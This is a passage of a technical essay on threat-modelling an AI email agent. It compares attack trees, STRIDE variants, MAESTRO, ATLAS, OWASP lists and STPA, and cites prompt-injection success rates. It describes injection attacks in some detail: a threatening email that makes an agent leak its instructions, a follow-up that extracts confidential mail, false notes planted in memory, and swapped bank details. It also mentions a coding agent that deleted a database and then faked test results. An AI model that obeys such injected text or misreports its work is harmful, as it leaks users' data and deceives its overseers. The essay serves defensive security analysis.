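| One agent in ten is vulnerable, at 36% per message, and the rest are immune | 10% |
| All succeed or fail together | 3.6% |

All five rows are consistent with the same 3.6% for a single message, so testing each agent once could not tell them apart.

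The problem is particularly serious for AI systems because a language model may refuse an instruction nine times and follow it the tenth. A conventional exploit usually either works or fails every time on a given version of a program, so repeating it gains the attacker little. But repeated attempts on an AI system are not fully independent, because they all face the same model, filters and approval settings.

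Published tests mostly fall between the two extremes. The last column of the table below shows the result expected from the single-attempt rate if attempts were independent. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat. The others come from Anthropic's July 2026 safety report for Claude Opus 5.

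| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

One reason for the shortfall is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on 14 computer-use scenarios, with 200 attack attempts at each. With extended thinking, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in a single scenario. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, attacks would have succeeded at least once in about nine of the 14.

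*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the pattern mathematically. For any one harmful prompt, the chance of at least one success grows with repeated attempts much as it would if the attempts were independent. But prompts differ widely in how often they work, so the average chance across many prompts rises much more slowly. An analyst who compounds a benchmark's average success rate as if it applied to every prompt will therefore tend to overstate the risk from repetition.

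However, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that attempts on a small open model were close to independent. It estimated a 99.6% chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed, or 93.6% if the attacker kept resending the same prompt. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than independence predicts. But Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the system they are targeting, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. An analyst without good data on this should report both extremes and then look for the steps that all the attempts share.

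The same issue arises when a company runs many agents on one model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks that succeeded against the most robust models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time. A message that works on one employee's agent may well work on a colleague's, so a company shouldn't treat its agents as independent chances to stop an attack.

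Multiplying the failure rates of two defences also assumes that they fail independently. Anthropic combines a probe that inspects incoming data with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and says that an attack has to defeat both independently. In its browser tests, the combination cut successful attempts on the older Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%. But those tests measured the two layers together and don't show that their failures are independent, so multiplying their separate failure rates could still give the wrong answer on another system.

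### How quickly the estimates age

Schneier warned in 1999 that the values in a tree change over time. With AI agents, they can change with each new model. In Anthropic's coding tests with extended thinking, the share of successful attempts fell from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5. A tenfold fall in leaf 1.2 would cut branch one from 3.6% to 0.36%, which is a fifth of the risk from the stolen login. But with 100 independent messages, branch one would still reach about 30%. The analyst can't say which branch is more dangerous without deciding how many attempts to allow for and how they are related.

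An estimate for one use of a model may also not apply to another. VentureBeat reports that the attack that succeeded 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface failed on all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. Neither figure is a safe estimate for an email agent. Tests also become outdated. Anthropic has retired one prompt-injection benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

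A leaf with no recorded successes still shouldn't get a zero. Willison (2026) advised against deploying a system in which prompt injection could cause irreversible damage, even after 6,000 attempts on an AI assistant had failed, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through. Even if those attempts were independent and typical of future ones, they would only rule out success rates above about 0.05%. Schneier (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that prompt injection can't be prevented in general, although developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. For each leaf, the analyst should record the date, model version, type of task and safeguards in use, and recalculate when any of them changes.

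### Defence nodes and attack graphs

The email tree includes the approval step only in the probability of leaf 1.3. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) makes defences visible by letting any node have a countermeasure, which can have a counterattack of its own. In one of the paper's examples, a company requires strong passwords to stop attackers from guessing them, so employees write the passwords on notes, which an attacker can find. For the email agent, "the user approves every external email" would counter leaf 1.3, and "the user clicks approve without reading" would counter the approval. This version is more useful for a design review because the team can see what each defence depends on.

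An *attack graph* shows how an attacker can move from one weakness to the next across a system, and many routes can pass through the same point. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL, an existing tool for computer networks, to applications made of several AI agents. The user lists facts about the application, such as which agent takes outside input, which agents pass data to each other and which model each one runs on. The tool then applies if-then rules to these facts. One rule labels an agent vulnerable to prompt injection if it takes input, its model has a known prompt injection weakness and nothing cleans the input. Another rule can then use that result, so the tool builds chains of attack.

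One of the two ATAG case studies is an automated email responder with five agents. The attacker first sends an email that threatens the sorting agent with termination and tells it to include its own instructions in its output. The drafting agent then sends those instructions back to the attacker. A second email, disguised as an urgent work task, asks for recent messages with "Sensitive" or "Confidential" in the subject line, and the drafting agent replies with extracts. ATAG produced a graph containing the whole chain, which is an advantage over an analysis that examines one element or data flow at a time.

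However, Gandhi and colleagues wrote the rules for the data-leak scenario themselves, so the case study shows that ATAG can express the attack but gives little evidence of whether it would find one nobody had described. The known weaknesses come from a database that, when they published, had 44 records drawn from three papers and their own experiments.

ATAG's risk scores also have the problem with shared steps described above. The tool multiplies the scores of everything a rule depends on. In the email case, the final data leak depends on the first injection both directly and through several intermediate steps, so the injection is counted more than once and the path looks less likely than it is. All five agents also ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so their failures were probably related.

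### Trees and category checklists

The email attack shows where a tree is stronger than STRIDE. A STRIDE analyst considers each flow in the attack separately and may judge each one safe, but the tree joins them in one branch. The tree also gives a beginner a better chance of finding prompt injection. If she asks how private mail could leave, one answer is that the agent sends it. If she then asks why the agent would do that, she may realise that somebody could tell it to, and that anyone with an email address can put text in front of the model. But she could also stop at "someone steals the login", and the tree would not show that she had missed prompt injection.

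A missing branch adds nothing to the total, as if the attack were impossible. A missing root is worse, because the analyst never looks for the attacks under it. An analyst whose only root is "private mail leaves the organisation" has no reason to consider a flood of messages that stalls the agent, a forged invoice that the agent forwards for payment, or a user who relies on a wrong answer. STRIDE would lead her to the flood through denial of service, and perhaps to the forged invoice through spoofing, even if she hadn't first listed them as goals.

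The contract sent to the wrong Maria fits the wording of the root, since private mail leaves the organisation, but Schneier's trees contain attackers' actions and nobody attacked. A team that wants to include accidents has to decide this when it chooses the roots. The team could use STRIDE's categories and its list of assets to find possible roots, then build trees only for the few outcomes it most wants to prevent.

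## Versions of STRIDE extended for machine learning and agents

Plain STRIDE reliably elicited only three of the nine threats in the earlier table for the email agent. Several researchers have extended it to close gaps like these, and two of the extensions are called STRIDE-AI. Mauri and Damiani (2022) describe one in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, having first presented it at a conference in 2021. The 2026 paper *STRIDE-AI*, by Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, describes a different method and does not cite Mauri and Damiani's. Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRIDE*, add a seventh category to STRIDE and automate the analysis.

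There are other mix-ups besides the shared name. Bandara and colleagues credit STRIDE-AI to "Zhou et al.", although they cite Mauri and Damiani for it, and their comparison table lists it as two separate methods. The "LM" in STRIDE-LM has at least three meanings. On a practitioners' forum, BillJacobs, in *What's STRIDE-LM?*, had heard both "lateral movement" and "leaking, masquerading", while Novack (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, uses the letters for "lack of accountability" and "misunderstanding". It therefore helps to check whose method is meant when reading that one of these methods works.

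| | Mauri and Damiani | ASTRIDE | STRIDE-AI of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagram | Adds the assets from each stage of a model's life | An ordinary diagram, which AI models read as a picture | Adds "probabilistic trust boundaries" |
| Categories | The same six, with new definitions of the properties behind them | A seventh, for attacks specific to agents | The same six, each with a new AI meaning |
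| Knowledge | Typical failures and known attacks for each asset | About 1,200 synthetic training examples | An example attack per category, plus OWASP and ATLAS checklists |
| Ranking | Average of five scores | Severity levels with no stated scale | Likelihood times impact |

### Mauri and Damiani's asset-based method

Mauri and Damiani start from everything a team creates or uses over a model's life, from the requirements to maintenance after deployment. They sort these assets into six groups and work through three of them: data, models, and "artefacts" such as the model's architecture. The data group has eight kinds of asset, including labelled data, which pairs each training example with the right answer, and the held-out cases a team uses to check a model in production.

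For each asset, the analyst works through questions from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering technique for predicting how a product could fail. She asks what the asset must not do, how someone could misuse it, what has gone wrong with it before, and what the end user would experience. She then matches each failure to a security property, which determines its STRIDE category. For example, labelled data needs authenticity and integrity, so she considers spoofing and tampering. A deployed model needs all six properties, so she considers every STRIDE category.

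Some of the new definitions change what counts as a threat. Availability now requires useful outputs, so a model that answers promptly with nonsense has an availability failure. The new definition of confidentiality is mathematical. Suppose a team trains one model on a data set and another on a copy with one entry replaced by a random one. The data set is confidential if watching the first model reveals no more about the original entry than watching the second, whichever entry the team replaces. If someone trained the email agent's model on the user's old mail, the analyst could use this definition as a precise standard for whether the agent leaks it.

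For the email agent, the asset list leads the analyst to the training data, which was missing from the diagram. The failure questions also work when there is no attacker. If she asks what an outgoing email must not do, an obvious answer is "reach the wrong person", which covers the contract sent to the wrong Maria. If she asks what the user would experience when an answer is wrong, she may realise that the user would believe it.

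An analyst using the method is less certain to find prompt injection, because none of the eight data assets is a live prompt, a retrieved message or an agent's memory. However, Mauri and Damiani define authorisation to mean that "only authorized parties can present inputs to the model". An analyst who applied this definition literally to flow 5 would notice that the email agent breaks it by design, since any stranger's email becomes part of the context. Their definition of integrity rules out unauthorised additions as well as changes, so it covers a false note added to the agent's memory.

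Mauri and Damiani's evidence is one case study that they carried out themselves, of a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power plants. Its best finding is that an attacker could change labels in the training data from "healthy" to "faulty". Devices at the plants sign each reading, which makes false readings hard to insert, but the energy company's platform adds the labels afterwards, so the signatures don't protect them. This result is specific and useful, but an analyst using plain STRIDE would also consider tampering if her diagram showed the stream of training data, and Mauri and Damiani did not run plain STRIDE for comparison.

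Mauri and Damiani rank threats with DREAD, which averages scores out of ten for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Their three threats averaged 4.0, 4.4 and 5.2, all rated "medium". Raising one of the lowest threat's five scores by two points would bring it level with the second. They accept that the ratings are subjective and recommend DREAD only for a quick first assessment.

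### ASTRIDE

The A in ASTRIDE stands for attacks specific to AI agents. Bandara and colleagues list four main threats in this category: prompt injection, context poisoning (planting misleading material in the agent's memory or context), reasoning subversion and unsafe tool invocation.

The analysis is automatic. The user submits a picture of the system, and three vision-language models, which process both images and text, each list threats, affected components, severity levels and mitigations. OpenAI's language model gpt-oss then merges the lists. The merging instructions require each threat's category, component, description and mitigation but omit severity, so it is unclear how the final list should rank threats.

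An analyst could also apply the seventh category by hand. For the email agent, it would lead her to prompt injection at the language model and to false notes in the memory, because the list names both. "Unsafe tool invocation" might also remind her of the wrong Maria, although the category is supposed to contain attacks. She would still miss the poisoned training data, which is not on the diagram. Bandara and colleagues do not specify which types of element get the new category. Applying it to all 18 elements would raise the cell count from 61 to 79, while limiting it to processes and stores would add only five.

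The evidence that ASTRIDE works is thin. Bandara and colleagues fine-tuned the vision-language models on automatically generated diagrams and set aside a sixth of the examples for testing, but they report no accuracy, precision or coverage for the test examples. They found that one model's error on the validation examples was up to three times its error on the training examples, which they acknowledge suggests overfitting to the training data.

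The ASTRIDE paper's main demonstration compares what two models found before and after extra training. Llama-Vision at first found only prompt injection, and afterwards also found context poisoning and unsafe tool invocation. This comparison shows the effect of the training, not what the seventh category adds to STRIDE. The paper gives no measurement to support its conclusion that ASTRIDE "significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification".

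### The STRIDE-AI of 2026

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz keep the six letters but give each a new meaning:

- Spoofing becomes impersonating a model.
- Tampering becomes poisoning the data or the model.
- Repudiation becomes loss of provenance, so that nobody can trace an output to its source.
- Information disclosure becomes model inversion, in which an attacker recovers training data through queries.
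- Denial of service becomes resource exhaustion.
- Elevation of privilege becomes alignment bypass, or getting round the model's safety training.

These meanings make AI attacks easier to think of, but they are also narrower. They leave out a forged email from the user's manager, which does not impersonate a model, and a contract sent to an outsider, which is not model inversion. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz write that tampering "extends beyond" modifying code, which suggests that the old meanings still apply, but the table that the analyst applies to the diagram contains only the new ones. A team that used only the table could miss threats that plain STRIDE would have found.

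"Alignment bypass" is also an awkward name for prompt injection. The table's example is a user who gets a model to produce content that its safety training forbids. Forwarding a contract, however, is an ordinary task for an email agent, and the request is wrong only because of who made it. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz put injection by email in this category, but a newcomer might check only that the model refuses harmful requests.

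The procedure has four steps, in which the analyst maps the data flows and marks the "probabilistic trust boundaries", applies the six new meanings at each boundary, builds attack trees, and chooses mitigations by risk score. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz don't explain how a probabilistic boundary differs from an ordinary one. A sensible reading is that its control works only some of the time, like an instruction telling the model to ignore commands in emails. An analyst who marked flow 5 this way would have a reason to ask how often the control fails, which plain STRIDE never led her to do.

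The risk score does not reflect this idea. It multiplies likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5, and a score of 20 or more is critical. Likelihood depends on the attacker's resources and tools. An attack that needs great resources and has no public tools gets a 1, and one that a beginner can run with an automated tool gets a 5. The scale does not account for how often the attack works, or for an accident like the wrong Maria.

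Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested a chatbot that reads customers' emails, which makes it similar to the email agent. They first rated injection by email at 4 × 5 = 20. They then stripped markup from retrieved documents and marked the emails as quoted material. The success rate fell from 80% to 15% across all five kinds of attack, and from 75% to 10% for injection through retrieved documents. They lowered the likelihood from 4 to 2, which reduced the total to 10, or "medium", although an attacker still had the same tools.

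The test is decent evidence for the two defences on that chatbot but not for the threat-modelling method, because a team that had read about prompt injection in the news could have added the same defences and got the same result. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that the scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement and plan a study with several assessors.

### What the extensions add on the email agent

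The table gives the likely results for a competent analyst who is new to AI, on the six threats that plain STRIDE did not reliably elicit.

| Threat | Mauri and Damiani | ASTRIDE | STRIDE-AI of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection by email | Possibly | Elicited | Possibly |
| False note planted in memory | Possibly | Elicited | Possibly |
| Contract sent to the wrong Maria | Elicited | Possibly | Not elicited |
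| Poisoned training data | Elicited | Not elicited | Elicited |
| Safeguard that fails once in a thousand runs | Possibly | Not elicited | Possibly |
| User relies on a wrong answer | Elicited | Not elicited | Not elicited |

These judgements were made without trials, and none of the three papers provides stronger evidence, because none compares the threats found with and without its extension. *STRIPED* (2022), a version of STRIDE for connected devices that attackers can physically reach, shows that such a comparison is feasible. It includes a comparison with plain STRIDE on a manufacturing case and feedback from eight security experts.

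### Whether STRIDE needs a seventh category

The best argument for a new category is that analysts find the threats their method names. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues provide some evidence for this from the company system that reads customers' emails. One of their three methods lists machine-learning attacks under STRIDE's headings but does not name prompt injection, and it did not identify that threat in any of the four processes they examined. The other two methods name prompt injection and identified it in all four. After reading the results, one of the company's developers called prompt injection "a real eye-opener".

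But the result depends partly on how the researchers matched threats to their reference list. The STRIDE-based method includes evasion, which they describe as manipulating outside inputs to change the model's behaviour or bypass its intended logic. That is very close to prompt injection, but they did not count it as a match. They did credit the method with data poisoning, which its list doesn't name either, because an analyst could reach it through tampering. More generous matching might have removed the difference.

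A seventh category can duplicate STRIDE's existing ones, as critics often object. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* classifies prompt injection as tampering, while the 2026 STRIDE-AI treats it as elevation of privilege and ASTRIDE treats it as an agent-specific attack. STRIDE's original categories already overlap, so duplication alone is a weak objection, but more overlap makes threats even harder to count.

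More seriously, category A combines threats that need different fixes. Microsoft explained in 2007 that each STRIDE category has its own set of possible mitigations, so an analyst who has classified a threat should know how to address it. Placing a threat in category A doesn't give the analyst that guidance. ASTRIDE's own sample output recommends input cleaning for prompt injection, context integrity checks for context poisoning, and access control for unsafe tool use. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* instead keeps its two kinds of tampering separate.

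Novack, who works for an AI security vendor, proposes two new categories, "lack of accountability" and "misunderstanding", and finds that 7 of 25 threats on OWASP's lists can fall into them. By that count, most of them fit the original six. "Lack of accountability" is close to repudiation, but "misunderstanding" is a more useful addition because it includes bad decisions that a model makes for lack of context as well as those an attacker causes. The example of the wrong Maria would fit there. A new category is easier to justify for harm without an attacker, which STRIDE's prompts mostly don't cover, than for prompt injection, which already fits two existing categories.

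The alternative is to add questions without adding a category. Shostack does this with PHANTOM-B, whose eight prompts include prompt injection, hallucination, training problems and over-reliance on the model. He intends them as prompts rather than categories, and accepts that some threats may not fit neatly under any of them. For the email agent, the over-reliance prompt would lead the analyst to consider a user who believes a wrong answer, but category A would not.

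This seems the better design. The category name "agent-specific attacks" would mean little to a newcomer, so the useful prompts in ASTRIDE are the names of the four threats. A team could attach those names to the existing cells, for example by adding "could a stranger's text act as an instruction?" to tampering at flow 5. The team would get the same reminder and could still use STRIDE's categories to look for a fix.

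## Methods and threat catalogues built for AI systems

Extended versions of STRIDE still have the analyst search the diagram, but change what the analyst looks for. MAESTRO instead divides an AI system into layers and lists threats for each one. Huang (2025) published it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, and argued that older methods, including STRIDE, leave out attacks on machine learning, unpredictable agent behaviour and interactions between agents.

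### MAESTRO's seven layers

The table shows where the parts of the email agent fit, with one threat from Huang's list for each layer.

| Layer | What it covers | In the email agent | A listed threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The underlying AI model | Language model | Poisoned training data |
| 2. Data operations | Stored and retrieved data | Mailbox, memory | Tampering with stored data |
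| 3. Agent frameworks | Software for building agents | Orchestrator, tool executor | A malicious library |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and cloud services | Not on the diagram | A flood of requests |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | Not on the diagram | Private data exposed in logs |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that cut across the other layers | Mail filter, approval step | Input that evades an AI filter |
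| 7. Agent ecosystem | Users, applications and other agents | User, correspondent | Misuse of the agent's tools |

The analyst works in six steps. She sorts the system into layers, checks each layer against its list of threats, and looks for threats that cross layers. She then rates the threats by likelihood and impact, plans the fixes, and monitors the system once the team has built them.

MAESTRO's layers 4 and 5 are useful straight away because the email agent's diagram has no servers or logs. The analyst had already found the missing log with STRIDE's repudiation prompt, but MAESTRO also makes them ask what the logs contain and who can read them, which matters because an email agent's logs may well contain private mail.

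The seven lists contain about 50 threats, which lead a newcomer directly to poisoned training data, a flood of messages, and disputes over who sent an email. Prompt injection is harder to find because none of the lists includes the term. It appears only in a later set of example designs, for a chatbot whose safety filters an attacker tries to bypass. But layer 7 includes "agent tool misuse" and "agent goal manipulation", and an analyst who asks how a stranger could cause either one has a good chance of finding prompt injection.

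Other threats are easier to miss. The impersonation entries are about fake agents and don't cover an email that only appears to come from the user's manager. The lists also have no entry for a safeguard that fails once in a thousand runs, although Huang criticises older methods for struggling with unpredictable agents.

They also don't cover the contract sent to the wrong Maria. When Bishop Fox applied MAESTRO to a flight-booking agent, its consultant included a very similar accident under layer 7, in which the agent books a flight for the wrong employee. Huang's list for that layer contains nothing like this, so the consultant must have thought of it himself. An analyst can record such an accident in MAESTRO, but the method's prompts don't lead them to it.

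### Threats that cross layers

The search across layers is MAESTRO's best addition, because plain STRIDE has no step for following an attack through several parts of a system. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into a server (layer 4), corrupts the agent's stored data (layer 2), and so poisons the next update of the model (layer 1). He lists five kinds of cross-layer threat: supply chain attacks, lateral movement, privilege escalation, data leakage, and misaligned goals that spread between agents. On the email agent, they suggest these chains:

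- A stranger's email (layer 7) waits in the mailbox (2) until the model reads it (1). The model proposes forwarding the contract, and the tool executor (3) sends it with the user's privileges.
- The same email persuades the model to save a false note in memory (2). Weeks later, the model (1) acts on the note, when nobody is thinking about the email any more.
- A malicious mail-reading library (3) copies the mailbox (2) to an outside server.
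- The monitoring software (5) records whole messages from the mailbox (2), and a contractor with access to the logs reads them.
- A supplier's own agent (7) sends a wrong delivery date, which the email agent stores (2) and repeats to other people.

In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, Leath and Huang (2026) built MAESTRO into TITO, a program that scans source code for threats, and applied it to an assistant that could run commands, edit files and query a database. TITO traced a path from a user's text through the model to the tools, with no permission check on the way. A developer could act on that finding, but Leath wrote TITO and Huang wrote MAESTRO, and they don't report how many threats TITO found with MAESTRO switched off. They also report that every agent with tool access had critical findings, so that rating doesn't help a developer decide which agent to fix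 first.

The cross-layer search also has no clear stopping point. Seven layers make 21 pairs, but Huang doesn't tell the analyst to check each pair, and a chain may run through three or four layers. The analyst stops when she runs out of ideas, as she would with an attack tree.

The layers are hard to apply consistently. Bishop Fox puts an agent with excessive permissions in layer 6 at one point and in layer 4 at another. Leath and Huang treat tools as part of layer 3 in some passages and layer 4 in others, although layer 4 was originally for servers and cloud services. This inconsistency does little harm if the analyst still finds the threat, but it makes a count of threats per layer almost meaningless.

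Teams should also state which version of MAESTRO they used. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open review in June, has ten layers instead of the earlier seven. The alliance's companion paper, *AI Agents* (2026), groups the ten layers into three domains: infrastructure and knowledge, the agent's actions and environment, and governance.

MAESTRO reviews vary widely in the effort they take. *Quickstart*, a page from an online MAESTRO playbook, offers a 30-minute version with ten minutes for the top threats. That allows about 12 seconds for each threat on Huang's lists, so the analyst can't consider them all. *Overview*, from the same playbook, sets out a ten-phase process for fuller reviews and says MAESTRO is probably overkill for a single call to a model without tools, memory or autonomy.

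### The network-monitoring case study

In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) applied MAESTRO to an agent they had built to watch a computer network for attacks. They listed ten threats, assigned each to a layer, and gave each a score by multiplying its likelihood, impact and exploitability, all rated from 1 to 3. They then carried out two attacks on the agent, which ran on a single machine.

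For the first attack, the researchers replayed recorded denial-of-service traffic at 10,000 packets a second. This slowed the agent's dashboard updates, which normally came every seven or eight seconds. The size of the slowdown is unclear because the paper gives the delay as about 13 seconds in some places and as a 13-fold increase in another.

For the other, they added 20 false records of serious attacks to the agent's history file. The agent responded as if the network were under heavy attack and recorded traffic for longer, which produced a huge file and slowed its analysis.

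These tests show that the prototype was vulnerable to both attacks, but not that MAESTRO was needed to find them. STRIDE also covers both, the flood as denial of service and the edited file as tampering. Zambare and colleagues call STRIDE inadequate for agents but did not apply it to their prototype, so the study can't show what MAESTRO added. They also proposed defences for all seven layers but did not test whether any of them stopped the attacks.

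The second test undermines their own ranking. They had given poisoning of the agent's knowledge a score of 9 out of 27, the joint lowest of the ten threats, because they rated it hard to exploit. After editing the history file by hand, they described the attack as "low-effort, high-impact". If they had raised exploitability from 1 to 3 to match, the score would have become 27, the same as that of the most serious threat. Two of the paper's tables also disagree on the main layer for four of the ten threats.

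### The main catalogues

Much of MAESTRO's value comes from its lists of threats, and an analyst can get longer and better-maintained lists elsewhere.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It follows the structure of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. A *tactic* is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting into the system or stealing data, and a *technique* is a way of achieving it. Case studies show how attackers or researchers combined techniques. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced a maturity grade for each technique. The lowest grade, "feasible", means the technique has worked in research, and the higher grades require a realistic demonstration or use by real attackers.

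ATLAS has grown quickly to cover agents. Zenity, an AI security company, helped MITRE add the first 14 techniques and sub-techniques that focus on agents. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, the number of main techniques rose from 66 to 84 between October and November 2025. *Secure AI v2 Release* (Cunningham, 2026) announced more techniques and case studies in May, along with a maturity filter.

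OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes several threat lists. Its most detailed list for agents, *Agentic AI* (2025), describes 17 threats with example attacks and mitigations. OWASP (2025) also released a shorter Top 10 for agentic applications, with contributions from more than 100 people. Its entries include goal hijacking, memory poisoning and exploitation of people's trust in agents (FINOS, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*). A separate Top 10 covers language-model applications in general.

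NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2) is a taxonomy meant to give researchers and regulators a shared vocabulary. The 2025 edition separates predictive AI, such as a spam filter, from generative AI, such as a language model. Within each type, it classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life when they happen. It is the best of these sources for naming attacks, but less helpful for working out where to look for them in a particular product.

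| Catalogue | Organised by | Size | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' aims and techniques | 84 techniques in November 2025 | Expanded in February and May 2026 |
| OWASP agentic threats | Six questions about the agent | 17 threats | 1.1, December 2025 |
| OWASP Top 10 for agents | Priority | 10 risks | 2026 edition |
| OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications | Priority | 10 risks | 2026 edition |
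| NIST AI 100-2 | Type of AI, then features of the attack | No fixed count | 2025 edition |

An attack can rank high on a Top 10 list without being common. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) explains that expert votes determine three-quarters of the ranking for language-model applications, and an analysis of more than 7,700 incidents determines the rest. Prompt injection still ranks first, although it is almost absent from the public incident data. The list's creators attribute this absence to filters that companies already use, but victims may also fail to notice or report the attack.

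Misinformation rose to seventh place on the basis of incident data, because wrong answers had set off wrong actions in automated processes. Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* that excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more power than its task requires, rose from sixth to third.

### Using a catalogue in a review

The OWASP list of 17 threats comes with six yes-or-no questions, and each "yes" leads to a group of threats. This is how they apply to the email agent:

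| Question, shortened | Answer | Threats to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent choose its own steps? | Yes | Goal manipulation, misaligned behaviour, untraceable actions |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | Yes | Memory poisoning, false information that spreads |
| Does it act through tools? | Yes | Tool misuse, privilege compromise, overload, code attacks, protocol abuse, supply chain compromise |
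| Does it rely on authentication? | Yes | Impersonation |
| Does it need people to take part? | Yes | Overwhelmed reviewers, manipulation of users |
| Does it involve several agents? | No | None |

Five "yes" answers leave 14 threats. The analyst can probably discard code attacks, since the agent has no tool for running code. For the rest, she checks the diagram for where each threat could happen. For memory poisoning, she starts at flow 7, which carries notes into the memory, and traces back to flows 3, 4 and 5, which carry a stranger's text to the model. She should write down why she rejects any threat, because a later change to the agent could make that threat relevant again.

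Some of these prompts would be hard to get from STRIDE. "Overwhelmed reviewers" suggests that an attacker might trigger dozens of harmless approval requests, so that the user is clicking "approve" automatically by the time the contract comes up. OWASP's entry on manipulation of users describes an injected instruction that replaces a supplier's bank details in an assistant's answer. The user trusts the answer and pays the attacker. The email agent could also give its user false bank details, without sending any email.

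The OWASP list's six questions bring it close to being a method, although OWASP says it doesn't follow a specific methodology and recommends that teams choose one. Other catalogues leave more to the analyst. The analyst could compare each of the 84 ATLAS techniques with each of the email agent's 18 elements, but that would take 1,512 checks, most of them pointless. Filtering the techniques by maturity would shorten the work but might remove a new attack that is about to be used.

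Catalogues are also useful after an attack. MITRE CTID's *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation* (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on, so defenders can concentrate on those. The investigators started from attack behaviour they could already describe, so their work shows that ATLAS can represent these attacks, but not that a designer would have found them in it beforehand.

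An analyst who works through an entire catalogue may still miss threats, and it isn't clear how long a complete catalogue would be. In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) reviewed 98 sources and counted 284 distinct attacks on agents, while OWASP lists 17 threats. Much of the difference comes from the level of detail. Truong-Le and colleagues may count malicious instructions in web pages, emails and documents as one attack if the mechanism is the same, whereas someone who split attacks by how they arrive would count three.

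A catalogue's limits also depend on its purpose. OWASP leaves general threats out of its agent list and refers readers to six other publications, including ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy. An analyst who followed every reference would soon have hundreds of entries and no rule for when to stop. A workable rule has to come from the method, for example "for every flow into the model, consider every threat in the OWASP list and record a decision". The analyst can finish that review, but will miss any threat that is in neither the list nor their own knowledge.

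The suggested safeguards need checking too. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 links in the literature between an attack and a safeguard against it, but only 278 (42%) included a direct assessment of the safeguard against that attack.

Accidents are a bigger gap. Truong-Le and colleagues exclude ordinary model errors. OWASP's "misaligned behaviour" includes harm without direct malicious input but is distinguished from random error, so the wrong Maria case doesn't fit well there either. OWASP lists the example of a coding agent that deleted a real database and then produced false test results under "supply chain attacks", although the description includes no attacker.

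### Starting from unsafe actions

Safety engineers have long had to deal with harm that nobody intended. *System-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, is one of their methods. Its central idea is that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed, because the parts control one another badly. Leveson and Thomas set out four steps in their *STPA Handbook* (2018):

1. List the losses to prevent and the *hazards*, which are states of the system that could lead to them.
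2. Draw the *control structure*, which shows who or what controls each process, through which actions, and with what feedback.
3. For each control action, find the circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause those unsafe actions.

Unlike a data flow diagram, the control structure for the email agent shows that the user controls the agent through requests and approvals, the agent controls the outgoing mail, and the agent's reports give the user feedback. The analyst focuses less on where data travels than on the assumptions behind each controller's actions.

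Take the action "send an email with an attachment" and the loss "private information reaches an outsider". STPA considers four ways in which an action can be unsafe:

| How the action goes wrong | Email agent |
|---|---|
| Someone needs it and it doesn't happen | The agent never sends a contract that is due today |
| It happens when it shouldn't | The agent sends the contract to the wrong Maria |
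| It happens too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent sends the contract before the user has approved it |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent keeps forwarding mail after the user returns from holiday |

The first row leads to a missed deadline, which is a different loss and would belong in another part of the analysis. The second row is the accident that was hard to capture with either STRIDE or attack trees, and an analyst using STPA finds it by asking a routine question.

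The analyst then looks for causes. The address book may contain two Marias, and the model may choose the one who wrote most recently. The memory may hold an old address. The approval screen may show only "Maria", so the user approves the email without seeing the address. Afterwards the agent may report "sent to Maria", which gives the user no reason to suspect a mistake.

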